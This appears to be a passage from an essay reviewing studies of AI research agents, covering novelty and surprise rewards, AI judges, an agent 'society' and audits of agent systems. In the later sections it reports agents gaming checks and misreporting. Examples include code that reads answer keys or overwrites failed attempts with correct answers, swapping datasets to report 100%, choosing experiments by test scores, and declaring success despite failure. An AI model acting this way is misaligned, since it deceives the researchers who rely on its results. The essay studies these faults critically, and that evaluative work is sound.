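| Model says it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The 67% is impressive. Checking whether a model's beliefs change works much better than asking it whether something is surprising, which hardly works at all. The paper's phrase "domain experts" is generous, though, because the raters came from an online recruitment service and typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Ratings of interest and usefulness matter more for choosing research directions, and they barely differ between rewards. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that both notions are too vague to measure, but it may also mean that the raters found the surprising hypotheses no more worthwhile than the rest.

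### When the surprise is a bug

None of these ratings measures whether the findings are true. Suppose the hurricane data use −999 for missing damage figures, the agent's code treats these as real amounts, and most of the missing figures are for storms with masculine names. Storms with feminine names would then appear to do more damage. After reading the output, the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30, so the share of "true" answers rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the agent gets the same reward as it would for a real effect.

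Even when the model's prior beliefs are strong, they seem to change too easily to protect against mistakes in the code. A person who was sure of the opposite result would look for such a mistake. In one of the developers' checks, GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, which is close to neutral. Combining the answers from before and after, as AutoDiscovery does, raised the figure to 0.74.

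Bugs may be fairly rare. Two annotators checked 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98% of the implementations faithful to the plan. But a reward for surprise favors the faulty ones, because an error such as a miscoded column tends to produce a surprising result in an experiment with a predictable answer. The tree search then returns to that branch, where follow-ups that use the same column produce more surprises. Testing also yields about 25 false positives for every 500 false hypotheses.

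*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of empty surprises. The original system asks for the model's prior belief as if it had run no experiments, so it can count much the same finding as a surprise repeatedly. If it has already found that feminine names predict property damage, its belief that they predict deaths should perhaps start at 0.7, and a rise to 0.8 would no longer count as a surprise. When the developers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking, the number of surprises fell by a net 37.5%. About 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared because the earlier results had moved the model's prior belief in the wrong direction. Human experts agreed that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 surprises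 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Using the corrected surprise in the reward barely changed what the search found. Screening candidates before testing them helped more. The improved system discards duplicates and hypotheses that earlier results already bear on, then picks the candidate least similar to its nearest predecessors. This selection step is novelty search applied to text. With these changes, the system found about 31% more hypotheses that were still surprising given earlier results.

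### Removing a novelty term

A social science agent called ExperiGen provides a more direct test of what a preference for novelty contributes. Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, describe a pair of agents that look for patterns in text and images, such as what makes an argument persuasive. One proposes a hypothesis, the other tests it with statistical controls, and they use the results to refine it. For each new starting point, the prompt steers the model towards a high value of

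plausibility + novelty

where novelty means distance from what the system has already confirmed. No program calculates either term. The model has to judge both for itself.

When the researchers removed the instruction about novelty, the number of significant hypotheses the agents found fell from 18 to 10 for a task on news headlines and from 16 to 9 for one on fake reviews. The agents kept rewording the two or three most obvious patterns. Predictions based on their hypotheses also became less accurate on data from new sources, by 3.1 and 5.5 percentage points. Removing refinement had a larger effect, lowering the counts to 7 or 8 for headlines and 6 or 7 for reviews.

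Finding more statistically significant hypotheses does not necessarily mean finding more true ones. In a collection of speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts that the speaker is a Republican, with a p-value below 0.001, but only because the phrase is associated with whichever party has the majority and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. More speeches from those sessions would only make the mistaken hypothesis look more certain. An earlier method accepted the hypothesis, whereas ExperiGen controlled for the session and rejected it.

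In the headline task, however, the extra hypotheses probably did include extra true ones. Even if all 10 findings without the novelty term were true, at least 8 of the 18 findings with it, or 44%, would have to be false for the term to have added no true findings. Data scientists who reviewed ExperiGen's findings put its rate of false discoveries below 5%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap. The system tightens its significance threshold to allow for repeated refinement but not for the number of starting points, so if every hypothesis were false, 30 starting points would yield about 1.5 false findings at most. Reviewers could still miss a hidden cause that the agents also missed. One finding, about the layout of sign-up forms, was later tested in a randomised trial on a company's website, where the new design brought in 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old one.

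The novelty term rewards new topics, where "new" means only that the system's own earlier findings didn't cover them. About 60% of ExperiGen's significant hypotheses were already in the published literature. The experiment is good evidence for telling an agent not to repeat itself, but it provides little evidence about whether to reward surprising answers.

### Training a model to propose unusual research

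Developers can also build novelty into a model's training. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write research proposals. "Night science" means loose, intuitive exploration that complements orderly testing. Each model receives only the title of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation and can take up to five actions. It can search for papers, simulate a debate, reverse an assumption, write, or stop. It also chooses how adventurous most of these actions should be. A cautious search uses the title's own terms, while an adventurous one looks in distant fields.

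The reward for a finished proposal is

(precedence + feasibility + relevance) / 3

A higher precedence score means an idea is further from earlier work. The system averages precedence and relevance over the proposal's ideas, but for feasibility it takes the lowest score of any phase, because one impossible step can make the whole project fail. If scores run from 0 to 1, a proposal with 0.9 for precedence, 0.8 for relevance and 0.2 for its least feasible phase scores 0.63 overall. A less novel proposal with scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 gets 0.70.

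To test the effect of training, Kargupta and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reconstruct a plausible proposal for each funded project from its abstract, reports and papers. AI judges compared these reconstructions with the model's own proposals. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model won 2.5% of the comparisons on originality and 0.5% on predicted citations. After training, it won 56.3% on originality and 29.9% on predicted citations, and a 14-billion-parameter version won 68.7% and 33.2%. Training with the same reward but varying only the randomness of the model's output gave 19.8% and 11.5%, so randomness alone did not produce the gain. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also covered a wider range of research types.

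The larger model beat the funded research on originality about two times in three, and lost on predicted citations about as often. The citation comparison was a hard one to win, because the reconstructed proposals drew on papers that the projects had already produced. But pushing further towards originality made the trade-off worse. When the researchers also rewarded the smaller model for intermediate exploratory steps, its originality rose to 61.6%, its predicted citations fell to 26.2% and its range of research types narrowed. One of the resulting proposals was for video lectures with deliberate errors for students to catch. The idea was distinctive, but the proposal included numerical claims that nobody could verify.

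The gain in originality is probably smaller than it looks. In training, GPT-4.1 scored each proposal's distance from papers it was shown, and in the test GPT-5.1 made much the same comparison, so the model was tested on a measure close to the one it was trained on. GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on originality 72.4% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. The improvement in predicted citations is better evidence, because a separate model that played no part in the training made those predictions. The study ran none of the proposed research, so the only check on whether an idea would work was GPT-4.1's judgment of its feasibility.

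## Controlled tests of AI research ideas and AI judges

Researchers have also tested AI ideas without relying on an AI judge for the final assessment. They have compared the ideas with work that scientists later published, shown them to the leading experts on the subject, and paid other researchers to carry them out. Only the last of these tests was a randomised experiment. Nearly all the models involved are older or smaller than the one Fujimura's agent uses.

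### Many ideas from the same few papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from 155 research areas in 12 fields. They gave the titles and abstracts in each set to five kinds of idea generator. The simplest asked a language model for one idea. The others followed published agent designs, including the idea stage of the AI Scientist, a simulated conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student, and a tournament that ranks competing hypotheses and revises the best. All five prompts asked for novelty, in wording that ranged from "one novel research idea" to "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". The generators produced 219,655 usable ideas.

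To compare these ideas with papers, Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and methods from each. They turned that text into a list of numbers, much as Hao and colleagues did with titles and abstracts, and calculated

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

which is 0 for two texts that the method cannot tell apart and rises as they have less in common.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
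|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score (for AI ideas, an estimate from similar papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers, and they were more varied than the AI ideas in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, the AI ideas were very slightly more varied, but the difference was not significant. Even ideas from two different models within the same area were closer together, at 0.570 apart on average, than the human papers were.

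Four of the five models were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all starting from 2022 papers. Its ideas were the least varied of all, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, although the papers they resembled had as many citations as the human follow-up work. One model and one year are thin evidence, but they give no sign that a stronger model would produce more varied ideas.

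In the other three rows, the comparison is less fair because the human papers are later ones that cite at least one of the starting papers. A paper may cite another for a statistical technique and then study something else entirely, which counts here as a human moving far from the starting literature. The agents were told to build on the starting papers. People given the same five abstracts and the same request might also have stayed close to them, but nobody tested this.

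The row on common topics measures how well the ideas matched popular topics, rather than how original they were. Tang and Yang took the 10% of keywords that appeared most often in a field's papers the following year and counted how many turned up in the ideas. An agent that found a neglected question would get no credit for it until the question became popular. The researchers who wrote the follow-up papers also had longer to notice what was becoming popular, because the agents could search only for papers available when the starting papers came out.

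The citation score has the same bias towards subjects that people already like. An AI idea has no citations of its own, so its score is the average for the 20 human papers most similar to it. The human score uses the follow-up papers' own citations. When Tang and Yang tried the averaging method on real papers, the results correlated at only 0.155 with the citations those papers received. The claim in their title therefore depends mostly on the first row, which shows a consistent but modest gap of 7.5%.

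### Asking the authors

Scientists may be the best judges of ideas that follow up on their own papers. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract a puzzle and some factual background from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. One example is why group loans, in which every member is liable if one defaults, are repaid more often than loans to similar individuals. The human hypothesis was that members monitor and pressure one another. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing the preprint's own hypothesis, then had 26 models propose hypotheses.

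They invited 112,101 scientists to each rate five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled non-participants in age, output, citations and past use of AI, but they may still have been more enthusiastic about AI, or more annoyed by it.

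Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, and they proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, regardless of which company built them. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two "deep research" agents, which also search the web, proposed a wider range of hypotheses. Bao and colleagues could not determine whether that range was wider or narrower than the scientists' own.

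Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses, which claim that one thing has no effect on another or no relationship with it, and all 26 models proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues blame the training text, because journals mostly publish positive findings and failed projects are seldom written up. The gap matters for reliability because challenging a doubtful finding starts with proposing that the effect is absent. Finding no effect would also be surprising where everyone expects one. But the study counted what the models proposed spontaneously, and they might well propose null hypotheses if asked.

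The ratings also suggest what scientists want from a hypothesis. With the other ratings held equal, each extra point in a hypothesis's probability rating went with a 0.31-point increase in scientists' willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues describe this as scientists discounting novelty, which is a little unfair, because novelty still counted in a hypothesis's favour, though much less than its probability of being right.

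They also preferred ideas like their own. If a hypothesis were 0.1 closer to the author's own, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, its novelty rating would be about 0.3 points lower, which would reduce willingness to adopt it by 0.04 points. But it would also seem more probable and more feasible, which would increase willingness by about 0.14 points, and willingness would rise by a further 0.13 points that none of the ratings explain.

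These results are all correlations. The same person gave all four ratings in one sitting, so a general liking for an idea could have raised all of them, and saying they would adopt an idea did not commit the rater to doing so. Still, the pattern is consistent with Foster and colleagues' finding that scientists mostly study known links. When people choose what to work on, they seem to want ideas with a high prior probability of being true, which, by the predictive value formula, also makes positive findings reliable. The preference for surprise that worries critics of journals enters later, when there are results to choose between.

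### After a hundred hours of work

The 2024 comparison in which AI proposals scored higher on novelty than human ones did not test the ideas in practice. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out one idea each without revealing where it came from. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. All were new ways of prompting language models, and participants could change details such as the dataset but not the method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers who did not know the source of the ideas scored the results out of 10.

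| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse. The human ideas had higher final scores on all four measures, but none of those differences is significant when each project counts once. Most are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but that overstates the evidence because the four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent.

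The fall in effectiveness makes sense because reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, whereas reviewers of the papers could see whether it had. The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment does not change whether someone had already had the idea. However, a finished paper does give reviewers more to compare with earlier work. Reviewers' disappointment may also have lowered every score, since the overall score after execution correlated highly with all the others.

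Some AI proposals promised more than the budget allowed. One on cultural role-play planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal called that plan a potentially major contribution. The participant who carried out the project used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer of the paper then complained about the lack of human evaluation. In all, participants replaced planned human studies in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

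Si and colleagues also found that scores before execution were mostly a poor guide to scores afterwards. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after execution had a moderately negative correlation. With only 24 ideas, this could easily be noise, but it is a concern for any agent that generates hundreds of ideas and keeps the ones that sound most exciting, because doing so favours ideas that look better than they are.

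### How AI judges handle novelty

Agents mostly leave that selection to AI judges, which can be checked against the scientists' ratings. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scale as the human authors. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web did best, but no model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the authors' on any quality. The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and explicitly encouraging them to use the extremes made little difference.

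The researchers then paired hypotheses that the same scientist had rated and asked which one the scientist had rated higher. They used some of the pairs to train a reward model, a program that learns to score ideas the way the raters did, and kept others for testing. Random guessing would get half of the test pairs right.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini with search, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
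| o4-mini with search, choosing between the two | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Reward model trained and tested on biologists | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained and tested on social scientists | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The judge gave many pairs nearly identical marks, which leaves no clear winner, so scores below 50% do not mean that it had its preferences backwards. The same model scored far higher when asked directly which idea was better, and a single reward model trained on all fields reached only about 63% on novelty. The advantage of training on experts' ratings therefore depends a good deal on how one questions the untrained judge. However, Bao and colleagues report that the direct answers changed when they rephrased the question in logically equivalent ways, which favours the reward model.

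They also point out that conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61% of the time, and that their model beats this. But the reviewers were reading whole papers, mostly in other fields, so the two figures are not really comparable. Nobody tested any of the hypotheses, so even a model that perfectly reproduced the scientists' ratings would predict only what scientists expect.

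AI reviewers of finished papers have a more specific weakness in judging novelty. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, had eight models review 685 papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected. They scored how closely the strengths and weaknesses each model listed matched those in the human reviews, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Three of the models they report in detail, including DeepSeek-R1, each scored 0.66 on novelty as a strength, but 0.12, 0.12 and 0.01 on novelty as a weakness. The models readily praised papers for being new but hardly ever criticised them for lacking novelty. The strictest of the eight recommended rejecting only 28% of the papers.

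Shin and colleagues used only rejected papers, so the test cannot show whether the models would at least have preferred accepted ones. The models also worked from the paper alone, which is probably a large part of the problem, since nobody can tell that an idea is old without knowing the earlier work. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) built a reviewer that extracts a paper's claims, retrieves related work and compares the two, described in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. It agreed with human reviewers' novelty conclusions on 75.3% of 182 submissions to the same conference.

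If an AI judge rewards novelty but never detects when an idea isn't new, an agent can score well by describing its idea as new, so it has little incentive to search harder.

Research funders have begun to use AI judges too. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses models to pick out the proposals that look weakest. Two experts then briefly review each of these, and the foundation drops a proposal if the model and both experts consider it weak. The paper treats a positive correlation with experts' scores as the minimum for giving a model any role in judging proposals. The best of Bao and colleagues' three judges met that minimum only narrowly, so La Caixa's use of two human readers seems like a sensible precaution.

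AI judges may also favour AI-written ideas. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues collected 32 one-page plans for eight physics and astronomy projects, with one plan per project from human researchers and one from each of three AI models. Human reviewers found the human and AI plans comparable, while AI reviewers consistently preferred the AI ones. The study is small, but if the preference is general, a judge that scores ideas for an agent is partly rewarding them for sounding like a language model wrote them.

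### The literature since ChatGPT

If scientists rely on models that rarely propose null hypotheses, published papers might contain fewer null claims. Bao and colleagues checked this in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no null claims. These shares had been falling, perhaps because of reforms that followed the replication crisis, but they rose in both fields after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, which uses more AI.

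This part of the work is observational, and the paper's claim that "LLMs sharply raised the all-significant share" is stronger than the evidence supports. The analysis compares years, not papers written with and without AI, so anything else that changed after 2022 could explain the increase. Chatbots might also be omitting null results from abstracts while the papers still report them, which would be a change in writing, not in research.

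The topics of the same papers shifted quickly away from those of 2010, and in medicine the range of topics first widened and then narrowed. Medical researchers also published a huge number of papers on COVID-19 in these years and then far fewer, which could produce a similar pattern. Hao and colleagues' comparison of AI papers with other papers is better evidence of narrowing, although it provides little evidence about language models.

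Grant applications show a hint of the same pattern. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that AI-assisted proposals tended to resemble ideas the agency had already funded. This is also a correlation, and people with conventional ideas may use chatbots more.

Bao and colleagues finish with a simulation. Each simulated study reports

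estimate = true effect + shared bias + the study's own error

More AI means more studies, and averaging over many studies removes errors that differ from one to the next, but not a bias they all share. If the true effect is 0.2 and every study overestimates it by 0.1, the average of a thousand studies will be very close to 0.3. The simulation also assumes that greater use of AI makes errors more alike, increases the bias and hides more null results. Hiding null results lowered its measure of net knowledge from 0.76 to 0.47. The best outcome came from a mix of human and AI work, with less AI in fields that already had many studies.

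Those conclusions follow from the assumptions, as Bao and colleagues more or less accept by calling the simulation an "existence proof". The simulation illustrates the same point as the earlier arithmetic on checkers that share a fault, and neither shows how large the shared part is for real agents.

### What a request for novelty changes

Every one of Tang and Yang's prompts asked for novelty, so their comparison with human papers cannot isolate the effect of asking for it. The differences between their five designs hint at that effect. The single request for "one novel research idea" produced ideas at an average distance of 0.265 from the starting papers. The conversation between postdoc and student, whose prompt demanded something unlike anything seen before, produced ideas at an average distance of 0.382, close to the human papers' 0.410. But the ideas from that conversation were also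 more alike than those from any other design, with an average distance of 0.541 between them.

The stronger wording may not be the cause, because the postdoc's prompt also required a plan that specified the machine learning models and datasets to use, whatever the field. That requirement would make ideas less similar to a set of chemistry papers and more similar to one another, even if the prompt never mentioned innovation.

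Under all five designs, the ideas differed from the starting papers mostly in method. About 90% of the ideas included a method that was absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new question. In one example, the starting papers dealt with how to pass information between distant points in a network. All five designs kept that problem, and four of the five proposals combined random walks through the network, a technique from one of the starting papers, with something else. The test for a new method is lenient, since a technique can be missing from five papers but standard elsewhere. New questions were markedly more common in sociology and business than in engineering or the natural sciences.

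The agents may have been following their instructions. One design's prompt asked for originality but also had the model reread the main starting paper to make sure that it "remains the focal point". A model can satisfy both instructions by keeping the paper's question and changing the technique, as much human research does.

ExperiGen's novelty instruction had a larger effect, probably because its agents could compare each new idea with a list of their own confirmed findings. An agent that is only told to be "novel" can compare its ideas only with the papers in its prompt.

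Asking for novelty also doesn't help find ideas that work. Si and colleagues took their ideas from a study that had asked both people and the agent for new prompting techniques. The agent's proposals looked more novel than the human ones, but they were no better, and possibly worse, when researchers carried them out.

Telling an agent where to look may change its questions more than asking it for novelty does. Fujimura's added sentence about societal problems seems to have redirected nearly all of the agent's candidate questions, and no request for novelty in these studies changed an agent's questions nearly as much.

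## What AI research systems do when they run on their own

People usually still choose the topics for research agents that work for weeks without help. They did so in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study that Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted in November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. The people who ran the laboratories set the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

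*936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) describes agents whose work ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

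### Credit for negative results

Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In human papers, by contrast, Bao and colleagues found no null claim in about three quarters of medical abstracts.

The low rate of positive findings, 22.6%, is compatible with most of those findings being true or most being false. If the agents' studies had a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5%, the predictive value formula implies that about 23% of their hypotheses and 83% of their positive findings were true. If flexible analysis had raised the false positive rate to 20%, with the same power, only 4% of the hypotheses and 15% of the positive findings would have been true. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output and got the same answer every time, but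 this doesn't show that the findings were true, because a false positive can be reproduced in the same way.

Agents in the first laboratory showed better signs of honesty. Of the 62 agents, 20 publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them, for a total of 32 corrections.

The agents were much worse at interpreting negative results. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. This inference is why human editors are wary of failed replications. Giving null results equal credit removes a reason to hide them, but it doesn't encourage careful wording. It may even reward weak studies, since the easiest way to get a null result is to run an experiment too small to detect an effect.

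Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. They once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Scoring results on how surprising they are would have rewarded that plot.

### Errors that appear only when the code runs

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with an agent as editor and agents as referees. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in model fees, or just under four cents each. The referees read only the text of a paper. When the account ran out of credit and the referees stopped working, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that none of the code did what the papers claimed. One submission's program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key, another's prompt gave the model the functions it was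 meant to discover, and the third's script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

The text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly disclosed the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost no help in telling whether the flaw was still there. The editor complained that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", and an agent that learned from their reviews would learn to disclose less.

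A guest editor then tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by writing code for each one and running it on the papers' own data. Of the 156 criticisms classed as major, 77 were serious enough to reverse a paper's main conclusion, as were 24 of the 120 minor ones. The criticisms were worth following up, but reading alone could not settle which of them mattered. Many of the agents also ran on the same model families and had the same blind spots. Under the earlier shared-fault calculation, repeated checks are nearly worthless in that case. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes MoltJournal, a newer preprint server that tries to avoid this problem by drawing each paper's reviewers from different model families if possible. Agents earn the right to publish there only by writing adequate reviews.

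Tests of older systems had already shown that faults in research are hard to detect from the finished paper alone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) collected projects by two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. Half of the projects contained one of four faults, some of which the researchers had planted by hand. A language model that read only the papers classified 51% of the projects correctly, about the same as guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it classified 74% correctly but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. This seems right, and the requirement would be much easier to enforce for agents than for people.

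### Hidden choices in earlier systems

Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have been trained on, which was to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. They gave each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names and in random order, and asked it to choose four. When the prompt included the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of the AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest fifth. Without those scores, the share was 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory did not favour easy datasets, but in 82% of its runs it chose the first four on the list.

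In another test, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so no legitimate method could score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller or artificial set rather than using the test answers, and its papers did not always mention the replacement.

The most serious fault was in how the systems picked which experiment to report. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between versions of a method by their scores on training and validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues ranked sets of five experiments by training and validation scores, then reversed the test scores so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test score. The AI Scientist chose that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, but never when the scores agreed. Agent Laboratory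 chose it in 10% of trials, compared with 1% when they agreed.

This is selective reporting, and it required no intention to mislead. It happened because the developers had let the selection step see the test scores, and that step favored good results.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked the first AI Scientist to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. It labelled all ten of its own ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known technique. It gave the same label to the two example ideas that the researchers had supplied, although the database it searched already contained papers under exactly the same name as one of them. This yes-or-no label was the only rating that affected what the system did next. The scores for interestingness, feasibility and novelty appeared to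 have no effect, although they look in the prompt as if they steer the research.

Five of the 12 experiments never ran, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One manuscript described an algorithm as energy-saving, although it cut training time only from 116 seconds to 115 and used more memory. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports similar problems with a different set of agents. Three of their four research ideas failed, and the agents repeatedly showed "overexcitement", declaring success despite obvious failure.

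These systems ran on models that are now old. Invented numbers seem to be largely solved where agents keep a ledger like the society's, but overclaiming has been more persistent. The *Journal of Agent Research* flagged it in about three quarters of its submissions.

### Rigorous papers with few new ideas

Schmidgall and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts out of 10 without seeing who wrote them.

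| Quality | Agents' average lead over humans |
|---|---|
| Claims in proportion to the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed for reproduction | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a set procedure for replicating its work. The other 34 laboratories' papers scored about the same as the human preprints, with no significant difference. Rigour therefore seems to have come from how people organised that laboratory's agents, and an operator who only gives agents a topic should not expect it.

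The scores may be unreliable because both judges worked from text alone. In another part of the study, all 21 text-only judges tested failed a simple test with scrambled words. Shin and colleagues also found that AI reviewers rarely criticise a paper for lacking novelty, so the gap of 0.39 may well be an underestimate.

The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Researchers compared 125 agent studies on it with 166 papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents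 had built. When agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into something other researchers could use.

This comparison is unfair to the agents. Conferences prefer papers with new methods that beat existing ones, and nobody filtered the agents' studies that way. If conferences accepted a quarter of submissions and none of the rejected papers introduced anything new, the share for all human submissions would be about 22%, almost the same as the agents'. That assumption about rejected papers is far too extreme, since people who submit know what reviewers want. A real gap almost certainly remains, but it is smaller than the one between 90% and 20%. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports the conclusion that such agents still need human guidance. That is fair for choosing research directions and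 perhaps less so for carrying them out.

The society's incentives were close to the reverse of a journal's. Null results earned full credit, and the best-organised laboratory concentrated on replication. These incentives may not explain why the work was careful but showed little novelty. No comparable group of agents worked under a novelty reward, and agents that had one, such as those in Tang and Yang's experiment, were not very original either.

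### Crowding around the leader

In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. In Kitcher's model, scientists leave a crowded approach because they would have to share the credit with too many others. A scoreboard gives agents no such reason to leave, and it shows all of them at once which approach is ahead. An early lead is also partly luck, because the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates that approach's true performance.

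Temporarily hiding the scores would be an easy remedy, but agents that cannot see what works may repeat one another's failures. The society's agents already built on each other's work very little, with citation chains no deeper than chance would produce.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of 10,000 agents that compete for resources. Lead investigators apply for computing time, and independent reviewers assess their proposals. A human "mayor" allocates resources but assigns no tasks. The only instruction was to improve pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. One laboratory reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30% less computing. The system provides for other laboratories to test such claims, but those that tested this one do not yet agree on it. Grant review in human science tends to mark down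 unusual proposals, and Asaria and colleagues would need to check whether their reviewers do the same.

### Beating published methods

Google's ScientistTwo proposes methods that beat existing ones, which the society's agents seldom did. Nam, Pfister and colleagues gave it 107 problems, each from a paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. The system lists the limitations of the published method, generates ideas for overcoming them, scores each idea for novelty and tries the most novel first. It tests each idea on a small part of the benchmark, and runs the whole benchmark only if the idea beats the published method. In later rounds, it revises ideas based on earlier results. It also adds the most novel untried ideas to keep the search from getting stuck near its starting point.

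The novelty score determines only the order in which the system tests ideas. The system drops novel ideas that perform badly, so an inaccurate novelty score can waste computing time but cannot make a bad method look good. Rewarding novelty at this stage is much safer than rewarding it when an agent decides what to report.

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. Excluding the 21 failures, the average gain was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of its papers with the human originals and rated them equal overall, slightly weaker in method and stronger in experiments. Each paper took two or three days and cost about $3,765, several hundred times as much as one by the first AI Scientist.

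With its integrity checks, ScientistTwo improves on the systems that Luo and colleagues examined. An audit of 49 papers reran the code, looked for broken rules, searched for invented references and compared the described method with the program. All 49 passed because ScientistTwo has agents that look for the same faults and correct them. Without those agents, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code, 19 of 1,840 references were invented, and one solution broke the rules of its task.

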